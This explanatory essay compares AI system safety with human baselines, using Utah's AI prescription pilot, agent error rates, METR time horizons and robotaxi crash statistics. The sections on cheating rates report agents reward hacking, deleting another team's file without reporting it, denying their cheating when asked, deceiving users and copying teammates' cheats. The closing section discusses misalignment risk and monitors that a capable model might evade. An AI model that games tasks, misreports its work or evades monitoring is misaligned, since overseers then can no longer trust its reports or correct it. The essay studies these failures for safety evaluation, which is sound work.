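The second comparison matters most when deciding whether to give a tool to doctors or patients. The Kenyan trial is the strongest example here because it followed real patients. The first comparison matters when a company wants to remove the person altogether, as one is now trying to do in Utah.

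### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract with safety and privacy terms. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions. According to TechTarget, the system can renew a licensed professional's prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

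The plan is to reduce human review in stages. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says that doctors check the first 250 patients' results in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. But Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* says that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which could mean far more checking. A Doctronic founder told Fortune (2026) that after these stages, doctors would review a random 10% of cases.

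Before its prescription refill pilot in Utah, Doctronic reported that its AI system matched doctors' decisions 99.2% of the time. In the pilot's first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, but the state has begun an independent review.

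The two agreement rates may not measure quite the same thing, but the gap between them would matter a great deal over many requests. Out of 100,000 requests, the system would recommend about 72,000 renewals. Doctors would disagree with about 6,500 of those at the pilot's rate, and with fewer than 600 if they agreed 99.2% of the time.

Agreement is a weak measure of safety in either case, because it treats the reviewing doctor as always right. It also counts all disagreements equally, though some may be trivial, such as a doctor wanting a routine blood test first, and others may involve errors that could put someone in hospital. The reviewers judged a recommendation the AI had already made, which may have made them more likely to agree. The 91% would be easier to interpret if a second doctor had reviewed the first doctor's renewals in the same way.

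The review stages could also miss uncommon errors. If one renewal in 1,000 were seriously wrong, doctors who checked 1,250 renewals would have about a 29% chance of finding no serious errors.

Utah's medical licensing board asked for the program to be suspended. The state replied that the pilot was still in its first phase, in which doctors review every recommendation, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to push for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors. Those are reasonable requests, but without the AI, patients might have had something other than a doctor's review.

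The pilot is partly meant for people who struggle to get a renewal because doctors are scarce or expensive. Some of them would otherwise run out of medicine, a harm that no agreement rate measures. Other patients have a doctor who would have noticed a new symptom when they asked for more pills, and for them the AI could be worse. A better test would offer AI renewals to a random half of willing patients, leave the rest with their usual arrangements, and count missed doses, drug reactions and hospital visits in both groups.

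## AI agents: error rates per task

Doctronic's system handles prescriptions one request at a time, so its mistakes are easy to count as a share of requests. The same approach suits AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step jobs, such as fixing a bug or processing invoices, with little supervision. Their work comes in tasks that a company can also give to a person.

Errors per hour would be a worse measure than errors per task because agents work quickly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. An agent that made half as many errors per task as a person but worked ten times as fast would make five times as many errors per hour.

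An agent's and a person's error rates have to be measured on tasks of the same size. If a project has ten steps and an agent gets each one wrong 1% of the time, its error rate is 1% per step but nearly 10% per project. A company could make the agent look nearly ten times better by measuring its errors per step and a person's errors per project.

### Half the error rate, fifty times the errors

Suppose a clerk processes 1,000 invoices a year and gets 2% of them wrong, which is 20 errors. An AI agent that gets only 1% wrong but processes 100,000 invoices a year makes 1,000 errors, fifty times as many as the clerk.

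Whether the company is worse off depends on whether clerks would have processed the other 99,000 invoices. A hundred clerks would have made 2,000 errors on the same work, so the agent would halve the total. But if the agent replaced one clerk and the rest of its work was new, such as going through years of old receipts, there would be 980 more errors than before. As with extra robotaxi traffic, total errors rise once the agent does more than two tasks for each human task it replaces. Agents could exceed that ratio much more easily than robotaxis, since running another copy doesn't require another car. The extra work may still be worth the extra errors if it recovers enough money.

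The error rate also doesn't show how many mistakes someone catches before they do harm. Suppose the clerk's colleagues catch 80% of the clerk's errors, but the company catches only half of the agent's:

| | Clerk | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices a year | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Errors | 20 | 1,000 |
| Errors caught in time | 16 | 500 |
| Errors that get through | 4 | 500 |
| Errors that get through, per 1,000 invoices | 4 | 5 |

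The agent still makes half as many errors per invoice as the clerk, but it now does slightly more damage per invoice. A lower catch rate is plausible because the agent handles so many more invoices. At three minutes per invoice, checking all the clerk's work would take 50 hours a year, while checking all the agent's would take 5,000, or more than two full-time jobs. If a recurring fault goes unnoticed for a week, the clerk will have processed about 20 invoices and the agent about 2,000.

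A company could have a second AI system check the first, but this may not work well. For METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues had models grade tasks that other models had designed. According to Antipov (2026), in *ИИ уже обгоняет программистов*, a Russian news report on the results, the models' grades agreed fairly well with the researchers' when the work came from a weaker model. The models were too generous when grading models at least as strong as themselves. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 5.5 scored some of GPT-6 Astra's tasks an average of 0.2 points higher than a human expert did. The problem may be smaller in ordinary office work, because an invoice is easier to check than a new test for AI.

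Errors also differ in severity, but an error rate counts a misfiled receipt the same as a payment to a fraudster. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, which a language model sorted by the harm described. About 79% involved negligible or minor harm, and 3.4% involved severe harm, meaning critical or irreversible. Nobody has verified the complaints, and the collection doesn't include the total number of tasks agents attempted, so it can't show how often agents misbehave. People are also much more likely to post a complaint about an agent than about a colleague who made the same mistake.

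### What to record about the humans

A company testing the agent against clerks would need to decide whom to recruit, how to pay them and which tools to give them. If it hired people online for a flat fee and didn't give them the accounting software the agent has, the agent might outperform them for reasons that have little to do with its ability.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology. Under it, developers should disclose most of these choices, including how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them and what resources they could use. Developers should also report any differences between the human test and the AI test or, if there was no human baseline, explain why one wasn't appropriate or feasible. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared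 three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. The reports included several of the recommended details, but many were reported inconsistently and a few didn't appear in any of the three reports.

Giving people and AI agents the same tools makes the comparison fair, but it may not reflect how people work now. The doctors in Microsoft's study couldn't look anything up, and a programmer tested today without an AI assistant would have a similar handicap.

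### METR's human timings

METR publishes more than most testers about the people whose task times it uses to calculate its best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR pays people to attempt its tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

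The people are skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR (2026) says in a January note on the measure's limitations that the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster.

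They also don't know the projects they are working on. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer and says its time estimates are probably longer than an expert would need in their normal job. If a bug takes a newcomer four hours to fix but takes the code's maintainer one, METR would record it as a four-hour task, though an agent that fixed it would save the maintainer only an hour. Familiarity probably affects errors as well as speed, because the maintainer is more likely to know what a change could break.

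METR estimates how long a task takes people from successful attempts only, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. Suppose four people try a task. Two finish it, in two hours and eight hours, and the other two give up after ten. METR would take the geometric mean of the two successes, which is the square root of 2 × 8, or four hours. The ordinary average would be five hours, and treating the failures as evidence that the task can take more than ten hours would raise the estimate further.

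ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data and found that accounting for failed attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28–47%. A ten-hour horizon would become roughly 13 to 15 hours, so on this point METR's method makes the models look less capable.

Dropping the failures also removes the human error rate. In the invented example, half the people failed, so a model that succeeded half the time would be as reliable as they were. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that models should be compared with people's reliability on the tasks, not with a fixed target such as 50%. It notes that METR has played down its data on human reliability because the participants had little incentive to finish long tasks. METR's choice is reasonable for measuring how long a task takes. For judging safety, though, the failures are the most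 useful part of the data. A better study would pay people enough to persist and record why each one stopped.

METR's human times for long tasks are mostly estimates. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It added 36 harder tasks for the November report, and specialists estimated the human times for 31 of them because a full trial would have cost too much. Relying on estimates affects the comparison with people more than it affects the trend. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% whatever the method. But if METR's human times were wrong by about as much as individual people differ from one another, the horizons themselves would be off by a factor of 2.3.

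How long a task takes people is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the AI barely rose as human time increased from two minutes to 30, then rose steadily beyond that. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

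### Current models against these people

By November 2026, METR was struggling to find people who could beat the best models on programming and optimization tasks. The models did worse on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

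Newsroom America also says that models "fell short of human performance" when they scored philosophical arguments. Antipov's more detailed account shows that the result depends on how long the humans had. The best models did better than METR's estimate for experts who spent five minutes on each argument, but no public model matched experts who had 15 minutes. The 15-minute baseline seems more appropriate if the model would replace a careful reviewer, and the five-minute one if it would replace someone who has to score many arguments quickly.

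### Being good at a task and being safe at it

These are capability baselines, which compare how well models and people do a task. A safety baseline would compare how often each causes harm while doing it. Suppose an agent completes 90% of its tasks and damages something in 1%, while a person completes 70% and damages something in 0.1%. The agent is more capable but does harm ten times as often. The person may complete fewer tasks and do less harm because they stop to ask for help more often.

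According to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, a December 2025 study by Stanford and Gray Swan, a security company, found that purpose-built agents can outperform most human cybersecurity professionals. That finding is useful to a company choosing whom to hire for a security test, but it doesn't show whether an agent is more likely than a person to attack systems without permission.

A 50% success rate is also far too low for many uses. According to METR's January note, some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating, especially those where errors are costly or hard to spot. The note also says that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. That many successes in a row would be just enough to rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence.

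Running 50 tasks six times each would not be a good substitute for running 300 different tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a task therefore mostly shows whether a model can do that task, and reveals much less about whether it can do others.

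### Cheating rates without a human figure

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, comes closer to measuring safety. One of its tests measures reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit for a task without doing it properly. Among the 20 models tested, the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, ranges from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

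*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A hurried engineer might have done the same, but one who knew the other team would probably have asked first.

The tracker's ranking includes no human score, so it can show which models cheat least but not whether any of them is safer than a person. If people cheated in 2% of the same runs, GPT-6.2 Astra would do better than people, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, at 8.0%, would do worse. If people cheated in 10%, both models would do better. Gemini 3.8 Flash would do better only if people cheated very often.

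Researchers have measured cheating in people, but usually on very different tasks. In a common experiment, people roll a die in private and are paid according to the number they report. Researchers then estimate how much the group lies by comparing its reports with the results expected by chance. This rate can't be compared with Gray Swan's, because the temptation to lie about a die roll differs from the temptation to delete a file to finish a job. METR's failed human attempts come from the same tasks the agents faced, but they measure failure to finish a task rather than misconduct.

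A matched study would give engineers the same scenarios, instructions, permissions and time pressure as the AI agents, without telling them the study was about cheating. It would have to be fairly large. If 25 engineers did five scenarios each and cheated in five of the 125 runs, the measured rate would be 4%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 9%. The true uncertainty would be greater, because someone who cheats once is probably more likely to cheat again.

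Even then, the 4% would apply to people in these 25 scenarios, not in their usual work. Gray Swan's average weights each scenario equally, so converting it into a real-world rate would require data on how often each situation occurs, as it would for Autoware's driving tests.

Researchers would also have to look equally hard for cheating by agents and by humans. Agents usually leave a complete record of what they did, while an employer may learn only about the human misconduct that somebody notices. Using these records to compare cheating rates would repeat the mistake of comparing every scrape a robotaxi reports with only the human crashes that reach the police.

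The records don't guarantee that anyone will spot the cheating. NIST, the American standards agency, warns that its figures on agents' cheating may omit cases its tool didn't detect. Asking the agent isn't reliable either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is more encouraging. It includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its instructions and deceived someone, and in five of them the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. But none of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. Whether a company catches more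 of an agent's misconduct than of an employee's may therefore depend on whether it reads the logs.

Cheating rates measured on agents working alone may also understate how often agents cheat when they work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

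One early cheat can therefore change the rate for a whole team, so 256 connected agents provide much less evidence than 256 independent ones. A confidence interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow. People also pick up shortcuts from their colleagues, so a fair human baseline for a team of agents would need many teams of people who can see one another's work. That would cost far more than testing 25 engineers one at a time.

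## Rare and catastrophic failures

Researchers can count how often agents cheat because it happens many times in a few hundred runs. Fatal robotaxi crashes are far rarer, and no AI system has yet caused a disaster on the scale that some researchers fear. A count at or near zero may mean that a system is very safe, or only that it hasn't been running for long.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a fleet has *r* fatal crashes per mile on average, that this rate never changes, and that one crash doesn't make another more likely. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a fatal crash is:

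chance of no fatal crashes = e^(−*r* × *n*)

Here e is about 2.718. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. Statisticians take the rate at which that chance falls to 5% as the upper limit at the 95% level. Since e^(−3) is almost exactly 5%, the limit is the rate at which *r* × *n* equals 3:

upper limit = 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. It explains why, in the earlier examples, a million miles without a crash was still consistent with a rate of three crashes per million miles, and why METR would need about 300 successes in a row to rule out a failure rate above 1%.

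One fatal crash raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3. A company that has one fatal crash during a test therefore needs 58% more miles to support the same claim.

### "Driving to Safety"

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used this kind of calculation to work out how far automated cars would have to drive to prove their safety. Their human baseline was the 2013 American average of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. They imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, or about 22 million miles a year.

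| What the company wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Injuries | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than the human rate (if it has no events) | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) | 1.6 million miles (1 month) |
| Its rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) |
| Its rate is 20% below the human rate | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

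The top row comes from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is 275 million. The bottom row also assumes the company wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They called for other ways to demonstrate safety and for regulations that could adapt as evidence came in. In their calculations, they assumed that the crash rate stays constant during the test and that the test miles resemble the miles the cars will drive later.

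*Driving to Safety* assumed a much smaller fleet than Waymo now operates. Waymo's vehicles drive about 22 million miles every six weeks, so 275 million miles is now feasible, but 11 billion miles would still take more than 50 years at that pace.

RAND's death rate is also in the wrong unit for judging a fleet. It counts people killed, whereas a company counts its own vehicles in fatal crashes, and many fatal crashes involve more than one vehicle. In the IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 0.022 per million miles. That is twice RAND's rate, partly because of the unit and partly because the study covers only city streets, not freeways. At the IIHS rate, a company would need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it was no worse than human drivers.

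### Waymo's fatal crashes

Waymo had driven twice that distance by June 2026, but it had been in at least one fatal crash. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. The middle row below shows how likely a lower count would be if Waymo were no safer than human drivers. The other rows show how that probability changes if the expected number is not six.

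| Fatal crashes expected of human drivers | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 2 | Chance of 2 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8% | 7.3% | 14.7% | 23.8% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 4.5% | 6.2% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |

The actual number appears to be two: the San Francisco pile-up and the motorcyclist's death described earlier. The motorcyclist died after a crash in Tempe, Arizona, early one morning in September 2025. According to Waymo's report to regulators, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11713*, the Waymo was empty and traveling at 8 mph, and the driver of another car hit the fallen rider and did not stop.

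That count can be checked against Waymo's safety page, which reports three crashes with a serious injury or a death up to June 2026. Its percentages for each city imply that two were in San Francisco and one was around Phoenix. One of the two known fatal crashes was in San Francisco and the other was around Phoenix, so at most one other crash, also in San Francisco, could have been fatal. This assumes that Waymo had the police reports for all its serious crashes, because it doesn't include a crash in this category until it has the report.

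A third death came in August 2026 in Dallas, where an SUV struck a pedestrian and threw him into a Waymo (Ardary, 2026, *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*). CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) attributes a similar account to the police. Dallas is not among the five cities for which Waymo publishes mileage, so neither the crash nor the miles driven there belong in the comparison above. In November, a crash in Phoenix involving two Waymos left one person with life-threatening injuries, according to a same-day report (Wong, 2026, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*).

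None of the three deaths seems to have resulted from a Waymo driving into someone, but the human count also includes crashes that somebody else caused.

Waymo had two fatal crashes where people would have been expected to have six. That is encouraging, but it falls just short of the usual standard of proof, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 121% of the human rate. The expected six is also uncertain. In the IIHS data, a fifth of human drivers' crashes happened on roads with speed limits above 45 mph, while none of Waymo's police-reportable crashes did. Fast roads are deadlier, so people driving on Waymo's streets might have had fewer than six fatal crashes, which would weaken the evidence for fewer deaths, as the top row of the table shows.

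### Why Waymo doesn't report deaths separately

Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference in deaths. It has published human baselines for fatal crashes and says it will use them once its calculations suggest that it could detect one. Until then, it counts deaths in its category "serious injury or worse".

Waymo combines deaths and serious injuries because a technology that turned serious injuries into deaths would appear to prevent harm if only serious injuries were counted. But the combined figure can hide a difference in the share of crashes that are fatal. Human drivers would have had 58 crashes in this category, of which about six, or one in ten, would have been fatal. Two of Waymo's three were fatal. If Waymo's true share were also one in ten, two or more of three crashes would be fatal only about 3% of the time.

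Three crashes are too few to support strong conclusions. One possible explanation is that Waymo has eliminated most of the serious crashes a careful driver can avoid, leaving those in which somebody else drives at extreme speed or flees the scene. Still, the 95% reduction in this category is mainly a reduction in serious injuries, and quoting it as a reduction in deaths would be misleading.

Waymo may soon have driven enough miles for a separate result on deaths. If its true rate is a third of the human one, the expected number of fatal crashes by about 410 million miles is three, compared with nine for human drivers. That difference would be just large enough to rule out that Waymo's rate is the same as the human one. At four million miles a week, Waymo would reach that distance in early 2027.

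### When the software changes

All these calculations treat Waymo's 271 million miles as the record of one driver, but the software has changed over those miles. The federal report on the Tempe crash lists version 10 of Waymo's fifth-generation system, and Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-15174*, on a Phoenix crash in May 2026, lists version 11.

A new version could be better or worse than the old one, and a record that pools both would be slow to reveal a decline. Suppose a company has two fatal crashes in 271 million miles and then installs an update that raises its fatal crash rate to one every 10 million miles, more than four times the human rate. Over the next 20 million miles, it would expect two more. Its pooled rate would then be four in 291 million miles, still 38% below the human rate.

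Restarting the count with each version would avoid this problem, but a fleet driving four million miles a week would then need about eight months without a fatal crash to show that a new version was no worse than human drivers. The company might have replaced that version by then. Waymo therefore pools miles across versions, and points out that researchers also pool data when they study emergency braking systems from several manufacturers. It relies on its release process to decide whether a new version is safe.

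Some faults also stay hidden until conditions change. Millions of miles on dry streets in Phoenix would not reveal either of two faults that led to Waymo recalls. In May 2026 Waymo recalled its software because, on faster roads, its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A second recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covered cars that might drive at speed into freeway construction zones.

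### The limits of testing

Engineers faced the same problem with aircraft software long before robotaxis existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that nobody could test a program for long enough to demonstrate the failure rates that aviation demands. By the rule of three, confirming a rate of no more than one failure per billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one machine, or 342 years for a thousand running at once. Cars averaging 30 mph would cover 90 billion miles in those three billion hours.

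Developers can run several programs at once and let them vote, but multiplying the programs' failure rates gives the chance that they all fail together only if they fail independently. For three separately written programs that each fail once in 1,000 hours, the multiplication gives one joint failure in a billion hours. Confirming that the programs fail independently would take as much testing as confirming that low rate directly. Separate teams do tend to make related mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 independently written versions of one program and found that they failed on the same inputs much more often than expected by chance.

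Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using Bayesian statistics, which combine what someone believed beforehand with what they then observe. Suppose you start with no view about a system's failure rate, and it runs for *t* hours without failing. The chance that it also gets through the next *s* hours is:

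chance of no failure = *t* / (*t* + *s*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. This estimate seems too pessimistic for most real systems, because engineers know something about a system before they switch it on. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that such knowledge helps but doubted that it could justify confidence in a failure rate as low as one per billion hours.

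Later researchers tried to include that knowledge in the calculation without letting it dominate the result. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) used conservative Bayesian inference in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. With this method, an assessor states only the beliefs they can defend and assumes the worst about everything else.

Suppose simulations and track tests make an assessor 90% sure that a car's fatal crash rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. Under this method, the assessor assumes for the other 10% that the car is only slightly worse than a human driver, because that is the hardest case to detect by driving the car. After 38 million miles without a fatal crash, the chance that the car is worse than a human driver falls below 5%, whereas the rule of three requires 136 million miles. But if the assessor starts out only 50% sure,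 the car must drive 149 million miles without a fatal crash.

So good prior evidence can replace a lot of driving, but the 90% is hard to justify, particularly when the assessor works for the company. An old version's record doesn't justify it by itself. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues showed in *On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced by a thought-to-be-better one* (2020) that even someone certain a new version is better will be too optimistic if they treat the old version's record as the starting point for the new one.

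### How one event can outweigh the rest

A low crash rate is also weak evidence about the risk of a single event that could kill thousands of people. Suppose a million robotaxis replace human drivers who would have killed 1,000 people a year. The robotaxis kill only 200 a year in ordinary crashes. But each year there is some chance that a fault or a hostile software update makes them all drive dangerously at once, killing 20,000.

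| Yearly chance of the mass event | Average deaths a year, including the event | Chance that ten years pass without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 100% |
| 1% | 400 | 90% |
| 4% | 1,000 | 66% |
| 10% | 2,200 | 35% |

With a 4% yearly chance of a mass event, the robotaxis are no safer on average than the human drivers. Yet their most likely record after ten years shows no mass event and 80% fewer deaths. More driving wouldn't make the record less misleading, because the chance of a mass event depends on the number of years (or perhaps software updates), not miles. A regulator would have to wait about 73 years without a mass event to rule out a 4% yearly chance.

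Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if a few extreme events make up much of the total. A short record usually misses those events, so its average is usually too low. By contrast, a million human drivers make their mistakes mostly independently, so the number of people they kill in one year is a good guide to the number they will kill in the next. Ice or fog can make many of them crash on the same morning, but not across a whole country.

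The figures in the table are invented, and nothing close to a mass event has happened with robotaxis. The number of cars on the road also limits how bad such an event could be. For the one in the example to happen, one car in 50 would have to kill somebody.

### One fault, many cars

Robotaxis have already failed together on a smaller scale. In early April 2026, the cars of the Chinese robotaxi service Apollo Go stopped across Wuhan, some of them on freeways. This seems to have caused several crashes, according to Understanding AI's newsletter article *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). China doesn't publish robotaxi crash data, so the full consequences are unknown.

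San Francisco has had smaller failures of this kind. Wired reported that nearly 60 Cruise cars stopped around the city one night in June 2022 after losing contact with a company server. In December 2025 a power cut put out many of the city's traffic lights, and Waymos stalled at junctions. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. The cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but they sent so many requests at once that the workers fell behind.

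A rate per mile or per car can't distinguish these events from ordinary breakdowns. Suppose each of a city's 1,000 robotaxis stops for one hour a year. If the stops are independent, the city usually has at most one stopped car at a time, and traffic goes around it. If all 1,000 stop in the same hour, they may block ambulances all over the city, even though the rate is still one hour per car per year.

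The power cut also shows why a backup can fail when it is most needed. Remote workers who each help one car at a time can handle independent problems, but may be overwhelmed when the same problem leaves every car needing help at once. A test that sent them only occasional requests would miss this weakness.

When cars share software, a repair spreads as easily as a fault, which is an advantage over human drivers. By the time Waymo filed its recall for flooded lanes, every affected car already had an interim fix. The importance of a shared fault therefore depends on whether the company finds it before the whole fleet encounters the conditions that trigger it.

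### The Cruise crash of October 2023

The fault behind Cruise's worst crash was present in its whole fleet. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but ran her over before stopping. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

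Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to find out why. The car had detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact. Pulling out of traffic is usually sensible after a minor side impact, and the software did so without recognizing that a person was under the car. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

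The usual human baselines are of little help here. A crash rate, like the ride-hail baseline, leaves out what happens after the collision, and a model such as NIEON covers only the driver's response before it. The average human isn't a high standard for conduct after a crash, either. The driver who first hit the woman fled, as did the driver who struck the motorcyclist in Tempe. The Cruise vehicle did worse than the attentive driver Exponent described, but perhaps not worse than a status-quo baseline that includes drivers who leave the scene.

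Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars the following month. It estimated that, without a fix, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had driven about five million miles by then. At that rate, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance was between 5% and 39%, so driving on the road would probably not have revealed the fault in time.

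Always keeping the car still after a crash like this isn't safe either. In November 2025 a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a moving Waymo, which braked and came to rest on his foot. It stayed there for more than eight minutes, until the emergency services lifted it off. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its cars less likely to move after a collision because of what happened to Cruise. A rule about moving or staying can't work well unless the car can tell where the injured person is.

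One event was also enough to end Cruise's driverless service, regardless of its crash rate. Teoh and colleagues note that Uber's program ended in a similar way after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. A company that judges itself only by its average crash rate could overlook the failure most likely to close it down.

### Harms with no human rate

No human driver can make a million cars swerve at once, so there is no human rate for that failure. The same is true of the worst harms that people fear from general-purpose AI, such as a system helping an amateur build a biological weapon, or thousands of its copies working at once against the company that runs them. Researchers therefore have to compare the system with something else.

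For biological weapons, evaluators can compare people who have AI with people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt biology tasks in a real laboratory with or without language models. Both groups could use the internet.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The difference is not statistically significant, but with only nine successes in total, the success rate with AI could have been anywhere from about a fifth of the rate without it to nearly three times that rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis of all the tasks together put the likely improvement at about 1.4 times, with a range that included no improvement. The trial makes it unlikely that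 these models give novices a very large benefit, but a modest benefit remains possible.

The baseline here is a novice with a search engine, and the choice matters as much as it does for cars. A model that knows less than a professional virologist would look harmless compared with one, but it could still teach an amateur a great deal. But a trial with novices can't show whether AI would help a trained scientist, who would start much closer to success. The models tested date from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

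Expected harm also depends on how many people try and how much damage a success would do, and even a precise laboratory trial measures neither. If a model doubled an amateur's chance of success and led ten times as many people to try, expected harm would grow twentyfold.

A trial like this is harder to design when the model itself might cause the harm. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, meaning their pursuit of aims the developers didn't intend, was low. METR assessed that claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or on how the company had trained the models to behave.

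We don't need a human baseline to argue that an AI system is safe because it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe. Similarly, a car that can't go faster than 5 mph is unlikely to kill anyone, however badly it drives. But the argument stops working when the car gets a bigger engine, and AI companies are trying to make their models more capable. METR described Anthropic's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR had also seen examples, left out of the public version, that made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

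The absence of a catastrophe so far is almost no evidence that the risk is low. Three years without one would be compatible, at the 95% level, with a yearly chance as high as 63%. Almost everyone thinks the chance is lower than that, but they base this on what they know about the models, much as engineers know something about a system before they switch it on.

A company can test one part of the case, monitoring, by planting harmful actions in the records that the monitors read and counting how many they catch. If the monitors caught all of 300 planted actions, the rule of three would put their miss rate at no more than about 1%. That figure would apply only to actions like the planted ones, and a capable model trying to avoid detection might choose something its developers hadn't thought to plant.
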